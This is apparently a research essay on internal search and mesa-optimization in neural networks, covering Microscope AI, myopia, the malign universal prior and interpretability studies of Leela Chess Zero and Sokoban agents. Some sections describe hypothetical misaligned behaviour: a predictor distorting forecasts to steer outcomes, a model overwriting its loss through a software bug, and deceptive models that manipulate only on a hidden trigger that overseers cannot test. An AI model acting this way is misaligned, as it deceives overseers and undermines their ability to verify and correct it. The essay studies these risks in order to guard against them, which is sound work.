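A planner optimizes after it receives a problem, whereas a lookup table that copies the planner returns answers worked out beforehand. Most trained networks are somewhere in between, so a usable definition of "search" has to specify how much work at run time is too much.

### Direct and amortised optimization

Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, distinguishes two ways of producing good answers. Direct optimization solves each problem when it arrives. Given a problem x, the system looks for the answer y that makes an objective f as small as possible:

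y*(x) = argmin_y f(y; x)

In a maze, x is the layout, y is a route to the exit and f is the route's length. Monte Carlo tree search is a standard example of searching at run time, because the program builds a new tree of possible continuations for every move.

Amortised optimization fits one function to a dataset D of problems that already have solutions. Training looks for the weights φ that bring the function h_φ as close as possible to those solutions on average:

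φ* = argmin_φ E_{(x, y*) ~ D} [ L(y*, h_φ(x)) ]

Here L measures the gap between the known solution and the function's output. After training, the system answers a new problem by calculating h_φ*(x). Training also involves a minimization, but over weights instead of answers, and it finishes before the new problem arrives. "Amortised" refers to spreading the computation used in training over all later uses. Millidge writes both formulas for a problem in Bayesian statistics, and the general versions here are close to ones a reader proposed in the comments.

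Using stored answers can be much faster than searching for them at run time. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) describes a batch of 1,024 problems that come up when training a model of handwritten digits. Solving them from scratch took 8 seconds, while a trained network produced answers of the same quality in 0.4 milliseconds.

Amos calls a model "fully amortised" if it maps problems to solutions without using the objective f. Engineers can train such a model on a dataset of solutions, or they can score its outputs with f and adjust the weights accordingly. Either way, the objective is part of the training process, and the finished model may have no representation of it. A model with no such representation would satisfy the no-optimizer condition under the 2019 definition.

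### Generalization and extra computing power

Millidge thinks the two kinds of optimization have very different safety properties. A direct optimizer with enough computing power can behave in ways completely unlike its past behaviour, because a longer search can find an entirely new kind of answer. An amortised system depends on how well its learned function generalizes, and he thinks current neural networks almost certainly can't generalize accurately to situations arbitrarily far from their training data. An amortised system also needs far more data. A chess program that uses tree search needs only the rules and a lot of computing power, whereas an amortised player would need to see millions of games.

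Extra computing power would therefore affect direct and amortised optimizers differently. With unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer finds the best possible answer according to its objective, while an amortised one becomes the best possible model of its dataset. If harmful answers are very unlikely according to the dataset, more computing power should make the amortised system safer, and the main remaining risk is that it generalizes wrongly. Millidge gives the example of asking a language model for a textbook from 2100 on how to align AI. The training data has no such book, so a better model would only imitate more accurately what present-day writers would guess it contains.

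The argument about computing power assumes that the dataset is fixed. A commenter pointed out that engineers training a reinforcement learning agent would mostly use extra computing power to give it more experience. The dataset would then grow to include the outcomes a direct optimizer could find. Some of these would be unwanted, and removing them might be as hard as controlling the search. Millidge's conclusion is therefore more convincing for a model that imitates a fixed body of human text than for one that learns from its own attempts.

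He also suggests that developers could predict an amortised system's behaviour in unfamiliar conditions before deployment, using the regular relationship between a network's size and its performance. Another commenter doubted this. Larger models will probably make fewer mistakes in unfamiliar situations, but nobody can list all those situations, so it is hard to predict how many fewer.

### Paths through a grid

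The 10×10 maze illustrates the difference between storing answers and working them out. Even with a fixed start and exit, the lookup table needs 2^100 entries, and a computer filling in a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years to finish.

Breadth-first search solves any one layout of walls almost instantly. It labels the exit 0, then labels the open cells next to it 1, then the unlabelled open cells next to those 2, and continues until it reaches the start or runs out of cells. It visits each cell no more than once, so it makes at most 100 visits. If it reaches the start, a shortest route runs from there to the exit through cells whose labels fall by one at each step.

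Now suppose the maze never changes. An engineer can run the search once, store the labels and delete the search program. A simple walker then looks at the labels of the neighbouring cells and steps to the cell with the lowest. Read literally, the 2019 definition counts this as search, since the walker has up to four candidate cells, a score for each and a rule for picking the best.

But the engineer could replace each label with an arrow pointing to the neighbour with the lowest label. The walker would take the same steps without comparing anything, and each cell would need two bits instead of seven. An overseer who rejected the labels and accepted the arrows would only be enforcing a preference about how to store the same answers. Comparing four stored numbers is therefore too little to count as search for any purpose that matters here. Nearly all the optimization happened when the breadth-first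 search calculated the labels.

The difference shows when the maze changes. Suppose the walker is on a cell labelled 5 and a new wall blocks the only neighbour labelled 4. It steps to a neighbour labelled 6, where the lowest label nearby is the 5 it just left, and it can go back and forth between the two forever, even if there is another way to the exit. If the exit moves, the walker still goes to the old one. Breadth-first search would find a route in both cases because it starts again from the new layout.

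Chess has far too many positions to label individually, but a network can learn approximate labels. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) describes a network trained on a chess engine's evaluations to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. The simplest version of the system, which the researchers call "searchless", plays the move with the highest estimate. It works like the walker, except that it usually compares a few dozen numbers instead of four and has learned a general rule for producing them. Almost none of the positions it played between moves 20 and 50 had appeared in its training data.

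### Mixtures of policy and search

Search can correct some of the mistakes in learned labels, though there would be no reason to look further ahead if the labels were perfect. In one position from the paper, the network's estimates favoured the wrong move, but a version of the model that explored the three most promising moves one step further found the only winning move.

AlphaGo combined learned estimates with search from the beginning. In the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, a policy network narrowed the tree search to plausible moves. To help evaluate the positions the search reached, a value network estimated who would win from each one.

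A later version, AlphaGo Zero, uses one network both to suggest moves and to evaluate positions. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe its search as a series of simulations. Each one starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached so far through that move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the probability the network gives the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. The network's preferences therefore have most influence early on, and the search results gradually replace them. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once and the program updates the averages along the path. After the last simulation, the program favours the move it has tried most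 often.

Search also produces the training data. The system plays against itself, and gradient descent adjusts the network so that its immediate move probabilities become closer to those found by search. This amortises the search, because the network learns to give immediately an answer that previously took many simulations. The next round of search then starts from better estimates. The final system trained on 29 million self-play games and no human games, which supports the objection that computing power can create data.

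The researchers tested the trained network with and without search. On the Elo scale they used, a 200-point lead corresponds to a 75% chance of winning. The full system scored 5,185. The network alone, playing its most probable move without looking ahead, scored 3,055. That is 2,130 points lower, but close to the 3,144 scored by the version that beat Fan Hui, which did use search.

Schultz and colleagues provide a more gradual comparison, because they ran the same chess network with different numbers of simulations per move.

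| Simulations per move | Estimated Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 2,923 |
| 100 | 2,988 |
| 250 | 3,088 |
| 500 | 3,131 |
| 1,000 | 3,157 |
| 2,000 | 3,209 |

They warn that the ratings of the searching versions are not accurate, because they are based on ratings for fast games, which these versions are too slow to play. The trend is still clear, and there is no obvious point at which the system becomes a different kind of system. Traditional chess engines consider up to millions of positions per move.

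The same continuum exists outside games. Amos describes "semi-amortised" models, which evaluate the objective while producing an answer. A typical one learns a good starting guess and then improves it with K steps of gradient descent. With K at zero it returns the learned guess, and the more steps it takes, the more it relies on direct optimization. For language models, a commenter on Millidge's essay compared two ways of using a reward model. Developers can train the language model until its first answer tends to score well, or they can leave it unchanged, generate many answers to each question and keep the one with the highest score. They could also combine the two.

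The amount of search can also vary between problems. Millidge cites research in cognitive science suggesting that people mostly act from habit when a task is familiar or they are distracted, but can plan when a task is new and important. He tentatively expects advanced AI to be a similar mixture, and mostly amortised because that takes far less computation.

### Whether a feed-forward network can contain a direct optimizer

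In Millidge's terms, mesa-optimization means that amortised training has produced a direct optimizer.

He thinks the structure of current networks makes direct optimization difficult. Direct optimizers usually need many repeated steps and a way to branch, whereas a forward pass has a fixed length and no loops. He is uncertain, and says the conclusion could be different for larger or different networks.

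A commenter replied that this was too confident. The idea that a direct optimizer must loop comes from familiar algorithms for searching graphs, and nobody really knows what architecture one needs. There are a great many possible feed-forward networks, in which information passes through each layer once, and some might contain a direct optimizer.

The maze is a reason to take this objection seriously, because a feed-forward network can search it breadth-first. In one such network, each layer has one unit per cell, and only the exit's unit is on in the starting layer. In each later layer, a cell's unit turns on if the cell is open and either that cell or one of its neighbours was on in the layer before. Each unit can calculate this with a weighted sum and a threshold. After k further layers, the units that are on mark every cell within k steps of the exit. A shortest route never visits a cell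 twice, so it has at most 99 steps, and 99 further layers are enough for any layout. The network needs about 10,000 units, whereas the table needs 10^30 entries.

This network has no loop and no list of routes waiting for evaluation, so an overseer looking for either would find nothing. It still performs a search, although its fixed number of layers limits how far it can search. A 20-layer version could only find exits up to 20 steps away. The construction doesn't establish whether gradient descent would ever find such a network, which would have to be tested by experiment.

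Longer searches can also take place across several forward passes. A language model reads the text it has written so far before adding the next token, so it can use that text to store intermediate results. Schultz and colleagues trained one version of their chess model to write out a small tree of moves, evaluate the positions and pass the results back to the first move in a single response. The prompt sets the depth and breadth of the tree, and the model plays better when they are larger. In AlphaGo, by contrast, the tree search is ordinary code outside the network. A no-optimizer condition therefore has to specify whether it covers one forward pass, everything the model writes before its answer, or the entire program in which the model runs.

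### Where a condition could draw the line

If search is a matter of degree, the condition needs a measure of search and a limit on it. One possible measure is the number of candidates a system compares. In *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, Vendrov (2022) calls a process more "search-like" the more candidates it considers before returning the best one.

It isn't always clear how to count the candidates a search considers. An empty 10×10 grid has 48,620 equally short routes between opposite corners. Breadth-first search finds one of them after visiting at most 100 cells, without listing the others, so one could describe it as comparing 100 cells or as choosing among tens of thousands of routes. The number of candidates is also a poor guide to how good the result will be. Schultz and colleagues included a basic tree search that has no learned estimates and judges positions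 by playing random moves. With 100 simulations it had an estimated rating of 805, while their network reached 2,988 with the same number and 2,923 with none. A strict limit on candidates would reject the basic tree search but accept the network without simulations, which is rated more than 2,000 points higher.

A limit on how many steps ahead a system looks would have a different gap. The maze walker considers only its next step, yet it can reach an exit 50 steps away because the labels summarize the rest of the route. Any system with a good enough value function can do something similar. Millidge also notes in the comments that long plans made in advance tend to fail because small prediction errors quickly accumulate. In practice, reinforcement learning systems that plan usually make a new plan at every step. Such a system could stay within the limit each time and still steer towards a distant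 outcome. The limit would also miss searches that have no sequence of steps, such as generating a million molecule designs and keeping the highest-scoring one.

The third option is to limit the range of objectives that a procedure can accept. This is related to the retargetability that NicholasKees and janus suggest looking for, and it would identify a path-finder that works for any destination. But it would allow a powerful search with one built-in objective, such as AlphaGo's tree search, which only tries to win at Go. It would also allow the maze model that only looks for green arrows, which is the original example of what the condition is supposed to exclude. The limit could also reject systems that hardly search at all. For a single fixed maze, an engineer could store the distance between every pair of cells, which takes 10,000 numbers. The walker could then go to any named destination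 by comparing at most four stored numbers at each step.

An overseer could impose all three limits and reject any model that exceeds one of them. The limits would have to apply to the most demanding inputs, since a model that usually relies on stored answers might search only when a problem is unfamiliar. Even then, the searchless chess player would probably pass, because it compares only the legal moves, looks one move ahead and has a single objective. A model that writes programs might also pass. One of Millidge's readers asked how to classify a system that solves a problem by writing code. Breadth-first search takes only a few lines, so a model could reproduce them from memory, without searching, and another computer could run them.

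## Predicting an optimizer and being one

Microscope AI depends on a model that predicts without optimizing. But people often want to predict the behaviour of other people, who choose by comparing options, and predicting a choice accurately may require working out which option is best. Hubinger raised this objection to his own proposal. He thought it quite likely that a world model would have to run some sort of optimization algorithm to answer certain questions, such as "what is the best action for agent A to take in state x?"

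His objection can be written as an argument with three premises.

1. A world model good enough to guide decisions can answer questions about an agent's best action.
2. To answer them reliably in new situations, the model has to work out which action is best.
3. Working this out means comparing actions against an objective, which is internal search.

If all three premises hold, a useful world model fails the no-optimizer condition even though nobody trained it to act. Hubinger mentions three responses. Developers could exclude such questions, which denies premise 1. They could have the model estimate the answers without optimizing, which denies premise 2. Or they could accept the argument and find a way to make the optimization safe.

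Suppose developers train a network to predict one strong chess player's moves from recorded games. Given the moves so far, the network assigns a probability to each legal next move, and its loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the move the player made. The loss doesn't reward winning, but a strong player who can force checkmate in five moves will usually do so, and a network that misses the mate will predict the next move badly. If the player were a beginner, the most likely move might be an obvious capture, and finding the mate would help much less. The pressure on the network to optimize therefore comes mainly from the skill of the player it predicts.

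### Excluding the questions

Stopping users from asking for the best move would achieve little, because "what will this player do next?" has nearly the same answer. Even the answer to "who will win?" depends on which moves the players will find. A filter on questions only restricts what users can ask, so the network might still search whenever an accurate forecast depends on someone making a good decision.

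Alternatively, developers could keep agents out of the training data. STEM AI does this for people, and Hubinger suggests that this also helps because modelling an agent such as a human makes a model more likely to become agentic itself. But he also notes that STEM AI could not help align later AI systems, since its safety depends on not modelling people. Microscope AI would lose much of its value under the same restriction, because running a company requires forecasting what customers and competitors will do.

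Removing agents wouldn't remove optimization either. A soap film on a wire frame settles into a shape with less area than any slightly different shape. A model that predicts the shape has to solve a minimization problem or have learned the answers to many similar ones.

### Estimating the answers

Relying on learned answers is called amortised optimization. Schultz and colleagues' chess network played strongly this way, without looking ahead. A predictor could presumably forecast most of a strong player's moves the same way.

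The network would do worst in positions where the player calculates something that it can't. Suppose one position in a hundred contains a deep winning move. The player finds it 90% of the time, but the network gives it a probability of 5%. If all the other moves count as a single alternative, the network's expected loss in these positions is about 3.4 bits higher than a perfect forecaster's. Averaged over all positions, the difference is only 0.03 bits per move.

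Developers might accept such a small loss of accuracy, but training would still slightly favour any change to the weights that reduced it, and learning a short internal search could do so. The errors are also concentrated in the positions where a person would most want the network's help. Estimation is an option for developers who can tolerate these errors, but they would still need to check that the network hasn't learned to search.

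### Making the optimization safe

The remaining option is to allow the search but restrict what it is for. Suppose the chess predictor contains a routine that looks for the player's best move:

a*(x) = argmax_a V(a, x)

Here x is the position, a is a move and V is the player's chance of winning after that move. The network gives a* a high probability and adjusts for the player's habits and mistakes. It uses the search result only as evidence about what the player will do.

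A different network might choose its forecast q for the effects of issuing it:

q* = argmax_q E[ U | the network outputs q ]

U is an objective that depends on what happens after the forecast. The forecast is therefore now an action, and the network is the kind of mesa-optimizer that safety researchers worry about.

The two networks behave differently when their forecasts affect the game. Suppose the player sees each forecast before moving, and predicting a queen trade makes a trade more likely. After a trade, the next few moves are easy to predict. An honest forecast gives a loss of 1 bit now and 4 bits over the following moves. Exaggerating the chance of a trade gives a loss of 2 bits now, because the forecast is less accurate, but only 2 bits later. A network that chooses forecasts to minimize its total loss will exaggerate, since that reduces the total from 5 bits to 4. Exaggerating would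 not help a network that treats each forecast separately.

The second network is myopic in Hubinger's sense. *Open Problems in Myopia*, which he co-wrote, gives the example of an imitator that never copies a person badly now to make later copying easier.

This restriction applies only to how the network chooses its outputs. If developers connected the predictor to a chess program and always played the move it rated most likely, the combined system would pursue checkmate about as well as the original player, because it would be playing the moves that a player trying to win would choose.

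### Partial agency

*Partial Agency* (Demski, 2019), which Hubinger recommends for a fuller treatment of the problem, is about systems that optimize through some pathways and ignore others. For example, if someone believes a door is shut when it is open, either changing the belief or shutting the door would remove the mismatch. People who are trying to have accurate beliefs change only the belief.

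Demski explains how training can produce the same one-sidedness. Let θ be a network's weights and D the data it has to predict. If the network's answers can affect later data, D depends on θ, and the loss is L(θ, D(θ)). Its full derivative has two terms:

dL/dθ = ∂L/∂θ + (∂L/∂D)(dD/dθ)

The first term measures how the weights affect the accuracy of predictions on the given data. The second measures how they affect the loss by changing the data. Ordinary supervised learning, in which a network trains on examples with known answers, follows only the first term.

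In the chess example, training penalizes the exaggerated forecast because it was inaccurate. It then rewards whatever parts of the network predict the easy moves that follow, whether or not those parts contributed to the exaggeration. Demski compares the parts that didn't contribute to parasites, because they benefit from the manipulation without being penalized for it. Manipulation could survive if the same parts produced the exaggerated forecast and predicted the easy moves, but he considers this arrangement fragile. Reinforcement learning offers less protection against manipulation because it credits earlier actions with later rewards by design.

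A network trained on old games can't influence its data, so the second term is zero and training neither rewards nor penalizes steering. This is reassuring about the incentives, but also means low loss provides no direct evidence about how the network would behave once players could read its forecasts.

Demski says that this is not an argument against mesa-optimizers. Once one appears, training may keep improving it as a single coherent structure. A mesa-optimizer could also give short-sighted answers throughout training while having longer-range goals. Another commenter added that agents with such goals can look myopic if they discount the future or are deceptive, so training could select them.

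In the comments, the researcher Wei Dai described how even a model concerned only with its current answer could be dangerous. Its objective might be to minimise the number stored as the loss in the computer's memory. It would then give accurate answers until it was capable enough to write an output that exploited a software bug and overwrote the number. One commenter replied that this would be very surprising, because training should favour objectives that are easier to specify from the model's inputs. Demski agreed with Dai that myopia doesn't fully guarantee that a model will fit its beliefs to the world rather than the world to its beliefs, though he thought it went a long way towards this.

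### Whether simplicity favours the plain predictor

Harmful optimizers seem at first to be more complex than plain predictors, because a predictor needs only a model of the world, whereas a mesa-optimizer also needs a goal and a way to plan. If this were always true, developers could avoid harmful optimizers by training for simplicity.

In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Demski warns that nobody knows how to prove such a lower bound on the complexity of a mesa-optimizer, partly because predicting agents already requires much of the machinery that a mesa-optimizer needs. The chess predictor may need a planning routine and a representation of winning to forecast the player's moves. A harmful version could reuse both, and would need extra weights only to direct the planner at a different goal. Demski thinks a fairly short addition might turn any predictor into a treacherous one.

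Penalizing computing time doesn't clearly help. A limit on the number of logic gates favours clever algorithms over lookup tables. The speed prior treats each doubling of running time like one extra bit of program length, so a program can run a million times longer for a penalty of only about 20 bits. Developers could make the penalty harsher, but Demski points out that a system such as an air-traffic controller has to run for a long time anyway. It could spread a harmful calculation over months and do only a little at each step.

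None of this shows that mesa-optimizers are common, and a proof might still be possible for narrower tasks. Demski suggests looking for tasks that share little information with agency, which clearly excludes predicting a strong chess player.

### Christiano's argument about the universal prior

In 2016 Christiano argued that even an ideal predictor could be dominated by agents with their own goals. His argument concerns the universal prior, a mathematical rule for predicting any sequence of data. The rule weights each program that could produce the sequence by 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits. It then discards the programs that contradict the data so far and takes a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions.

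Suppose someone uses this rule to predict what a camera will record. One program that fits the data simulates our universe and reads off what reaches the camera. Another simulates a different universe in which intelligent life evolves. The inhabitants realize that somebody elsewhere may be using the program that simulates their universe to make predictions. They arrange for its output to match the camera's recordings until an important decision, and then change it to influence the decision.

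The second program doesn't have to describe the inhabitants, because they evolve, so it may be much simpler than it sounds. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) argues that a universe with simple laws may take very few bits to specify, and gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells whose simple rules produce very complex patterns. The program may even have an advantage over the straightforward one. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) explains that the straightforward program has to specify where in the universe the data comes from, which could be anywhere, even inside a star. The inhabitants can restrict themselves to places where someone is making decisions. If only one place in a quadrillion qualifies, this saves about 50 bits.

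The main reply is that no computer can calculate the universal prior. Hubinger notes that the argument relies on this uncomputable limit, and that practical approximations could be completely fine. The essay *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* adds that the inhabitants run on an ordinary program, so they can't calculate the prior or simulate anyone who uses it. They can therefore influence the ideal rule, but they can't know what output would serve them. They could simulate people using a practical approximation, but they couldn't influence it, because a practical method would favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe before making its first prediction is extremely slow.

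A commenter objected that manipulation doesn't require an exact simulation. For example, an expert advising a government can guess what will persuade it without building a copy of it. The essay's author replied that an idealization can leave out what determines the result. For example, a model of airflow that ignores the thin layer of air next to a wing can be badly wrong about the forces on the wing.

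Wyeth had been sceptical of Christiano's argument but came to think it has no obvious logical flaw. It does require a simple universe where life evolves fairly quickly, has a great deal of computing power and cares very much about influencing other universes. He guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

In the discussion of his post, one commenter suggested a computable prediction rule that considers only programs below a fixed length and running time. The rule's total loss exceeds that of any predictor in the set by at most roughly that predictor's length in bits. Another commenter doubted that such a bound could exclude mesa-optimizers, because it doesn't control when the errors happen. If the predictor is 1,000 bits long, the rule could make a hundred errors of 10 bits each, all on important decisions, each time giving a probability of about one in a thousand to what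 actually happens.

The story about other universes is weak evidence about neural networks, because gradient descent doesn't consider every possible program. The problem with average accuracy is more general. Demski points out that even if a predictor is close to ideal on average, its rare errors can be catastrophic if an adversary chooses when they happen.

### What the condition should forbid

The no-optimizer condition could forbid all internal search, or only search that selects the model's outputs for their consequences. The broad version would exclude any chess predictor that searches for the player's best move, and probably some of the best predictors of people. The narrower version would allow these predictors but still forbid a network that distorts its forecasts to influence the player. The narrower version is better for models that have to predict agents, provided an overseer can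 check that a model meets it.

It would be hard to check whether a network is predicting an optimizer or being one, because it might use the same circuit for both. Suppose the chess predictor has one planning routine, which takes a situation and an objective and returns an action. The network can use this routine to forecast the player's moves, but could also use it to choose its own outputs. An overseer who finds the routine has learned only that the network can plan. Looking at which options the routine considers may not help either, because if the network writes out moves as text, the same knight move can be both the player's option and the network's output.

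The overseer therefore has to find out why the network chose the move. One test is to describe the player as someone who prefers draws, which should change the forecast. Another is to tell the network that a bookmaker will use the forecast after the player has moved. That use can't affect the move, so it shouldn't affect an honest forecast. These tests could expose a crude manipulator, but not one that manipulates only when given a signal the overseer can't produce, such as the factors of RSA-2048. To rule that out, the overseer would have to trace every route by which the planner could receive a different objective or control the output, including routes that are inactive in every test.

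Hubinger hoped that myopia would be easier to verify than the absence of deception, and it may be. But he warned that verifying it could be much harder if a model is allowed to plan within an episode, such as a single game, and only has to ignore later episodes. The overseer would then have to show that the model's planning never extends past the end of the game.

Demski calls the broad version "tight" because it deliberately covers more than the dangerous cases, so ruling out everything it covers also rules out the danger. The narrower version loses this advantage. For each search in the network, the overseer has to identify the objective and trace how the network uses the result, which is much of the work the original proposal was meant to avoid. Scientist AI is a later design intended from the start to explain and predict without pursuing goals. Without such a design, the narrower condition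 is worth the extra work only when accurate prediction requires search.

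## Search and learning algorithms found inside trained networks

When Hubinger guessed in 2021 that most models were not mesa-optimizers, nobody understood the inside of a network well enough to check. Researchers can now partly check this in some small networks. They have found pieces of planning algorithms in networks that play chess and the puzzle game Sokoban, and weaker evidence of planning in language models. Most of these findings show only one or two of the three parts in the 2019 definition of search (candidates, a search procedure and an explicit objective).

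### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine similar to DeepMind's AlphaZero. It has a network that suggests moves and a tree search outside the network that tests them. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies only the part of the network that suggests moves, without the tree search. The network is a transformer, the architecture that language models use, with 15 layers and 109 million weights. In one forward pass, it turns a position into a probability for every legal move. Its training data came from tree searches by an earlier version of the system, so training rewarded it for reproducing the result of a search in a single pass.

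A large collection of rules of thumb might do this well, so the researchers looked for positions where such rules would probably fail. From 900,000 puzzles, each with one winning first move, they kept the about 22,500 that Leela could solve but a smaller, weaker version of it could not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. The paper counts each player's turn separately, so the rook move is the third move in the line.

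Leela has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares at every layer, which let the researchers find where it stores information about the rook move. They used activation patching, which means replacing some activations with those from another input to test their effect on the output. The other input was the same position with a small alteration, such as a missing piece. They chose alterations that changed Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network, to isolate what Leela computes that the weaker network doesn't.

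Patching the landing square of the third move in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching even the most sensitive of the 61 squares that were neither the altered square nor a landing square of the first or third move lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

The information about the third move also has to reach the part of the network that picks the first move. Transformers pass information between positions through components called attention heads, and one head in layer 12 often carries this information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting this connection, one of about 1.5 million, to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections had much less effect.

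Other heads link squares that a particular piece could move between, such as squares a knight's move apart. The researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information away from the third move's landing square. This lowered the log odds of the best move by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested, which suggests the network works out what the piece could do after it lands there.

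They also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads specific information from a network's activations. It identified the third move's landing square 92% of the time. The same kind of probe was right only 15% of the time on a copy of Leela with random weights, so most of the first probe's accuracy depended on what Leela had learned in training.

These results are good evidence of look-ahead, in the sense that Leela's choice of first move depends on an internal representation of a later one. They are not yet evidence of search, because Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several. They also picked unusually difficult positions, so look-ahead may matter much less in ordinary ones.

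### Comparing two lines of play

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether the same network compares lines of play. He selected 609 puzzles in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of about one half, and patched squares that mattered to only one of the two lines. Damaging the third move of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. The head in layer 12 also appeared to carry information back along each line independently. Leela therefore seems to represent at least two candidate lines at once, and its representation of how each continues affects which one it picks.

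Cruz also found effects from the fifth and seventh moves, although they weaken with distance and the seventh seems close to the network's limit. The head that carries information back from the third move also does so from the fifth, and the same patterns of squares activate it at different depths. This looks more like one reusable operation, as one would expect from an algorithm, than a separate rule for each depth.

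But Cruz says he cannot tell whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. His results meet the first part of the 2019 definition in a small way, since there are two candidates, and they make the second part plausible. Neither study found an objective that the look-ahead uses to score the lines. Leela has a second output that estimates the chance of winning, but the look-ahead doesn't necessarily score lines by that estimate.

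### When the network finds the right move and plays another

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that Leela's look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. They used the logit lens, which feeds each layer's activations directly to the output stage to show the move the network would have chosen if it had stopped there. An intermediate layer often ranked the winning move first, but the full network then played a different move.

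They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, along with 23,601 solved ones that met the same difficulty criteria. The earlier tests showed similar patterns on the forgotten puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. Probes could decode the third move in up to 79% of them, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, Leela estimated a higher chance of winning from the position after the correct move than from the position after the move it played.

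The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and Leela usually chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that Leela had learned a bias toward safe play. To test this, they calculated a direction in the activations of layer 13 that reduces the weight on the opponent's threats, and shifted the activations along it. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change raised the success rate from 88.6% to 92.4%, although it caused 129 new failures.

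On the forgotten puzzles, the tree search that produces Leela's training targets put an average of 93% of its visits on the correct move, so the training objective didn't cause the forgetting. The preference for safe moves presumably works well in ordinary games. In a tournament, moves read from the next-to-last layer earned a rating of 1,670 and moves from the complete network earned 2,268, so the last layer greatly improves play overall even though it gets these puzzles wrong.

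An overseer who finds a search inside a network can't tell from that alone how the network will behave, because other computations might overrule the search. Cautious behaviour doesn't show that the search is absent or inactive either, and a simple change to the activations may be enough to give it control. Leela seems to be the kind of mixture Millidge expected, with some calculation at run time inside a system that relies heavily on learned habits.

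### Plans in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid with walls. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish. The networks discussed here learned the game by reinforcement learning, with no planning program and no model of the rules. Their architecture, which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019, is recurrent, meaning it keeps a memory from one step to the next. In the most studied version, three layers run three times before every move. The memory is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each layer.

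These networks solve more levels if they get extra time before the first move, which suggests planning but doesn't prove it. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for saying that an agent plans: it has to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. Unlike the 2019 definition, these conditions don't require an explicit objective.

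The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Probes that read the network's memory did far better than probes that read the board. Together, the predictions for all the squares formed a map of intended routes, which usually connected boxes to targets.

The map changed as the network ran. Routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at a time. In some levels, an obvious but impossible route appeared first, and a longer one that was possible then replaced it. The researchers take this as a sign that the network evaluates its plans, though they support this with examples and not a measured rate.

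They also made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. Over those rounds, the plans they read from its memory predicted its later actions more and more accurately. A fixed set of stored answers would not improve with extra computation, so the result is evidence of direct optimization.

To test whether the plans cause the behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then edited the agent's memory to mark squares on the short route as unused and to point towards the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size using directions from untrained probes.

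| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, untrained probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, untrained probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The edits to the box's route were less reliable, but they worked much more often than the untrained ones. The agent began to benefit from extra time early in training, at about the point when these representations became clear, which is further evidence that it uses them to plan.

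### How the Sokoban planner works

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied another network with this architecture and traced much of its algorithm in the weights. The network's memory has 96 channels, each a map of the board. Of these, 59 store routes, and the researchers call them path channels. Most path channels represent one direction of movement, and some combine several.

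Suppose a box has to go two squares down and then two squares right to reach a target. In the network, a "down" channel is active at the first two squares of the route and a "right" channel at the next two. The channel active at the box's current square gives the direction of the next push. If two boxes need to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the later push until the first box has passed, and then a short-term channel takes over.

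The network builds a route in several stages.

1. **Starting.** Weights that respond to the picture of the board activate a few path squares beside the boxes, the player and the targets. These first pieces lead away from the boxes and towards the targets.
2. **Extending.** Weights between the path channels copy activity to the next square. One set extends routes forwards from the boxes and another extends them backwards from the targets. Weaker connections between channels for different directions let a route turn, so it tends to continue straight until something blocks it.
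3. **Stopping and pruning.** Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which stops a route from passing through them. The extension weights also carry the negative activity back along a route that has run into an obstacle. This erases its last few steps and lets another route develop, which is a form of backtracking.
4. **Choosing.** Where routes in different directions compete for a square, the short-term channels suppress one another, and the most active one soon shuts down the rest.
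5. **Acting.** A few other channels pick out the direction at the player's position and pass it to the output.

In one level, a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right or by going right and then down. Both routes were active at first, but only the one starting with "down" stayed active, because the suppressing weights slightly favour it. When the researchers cut the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

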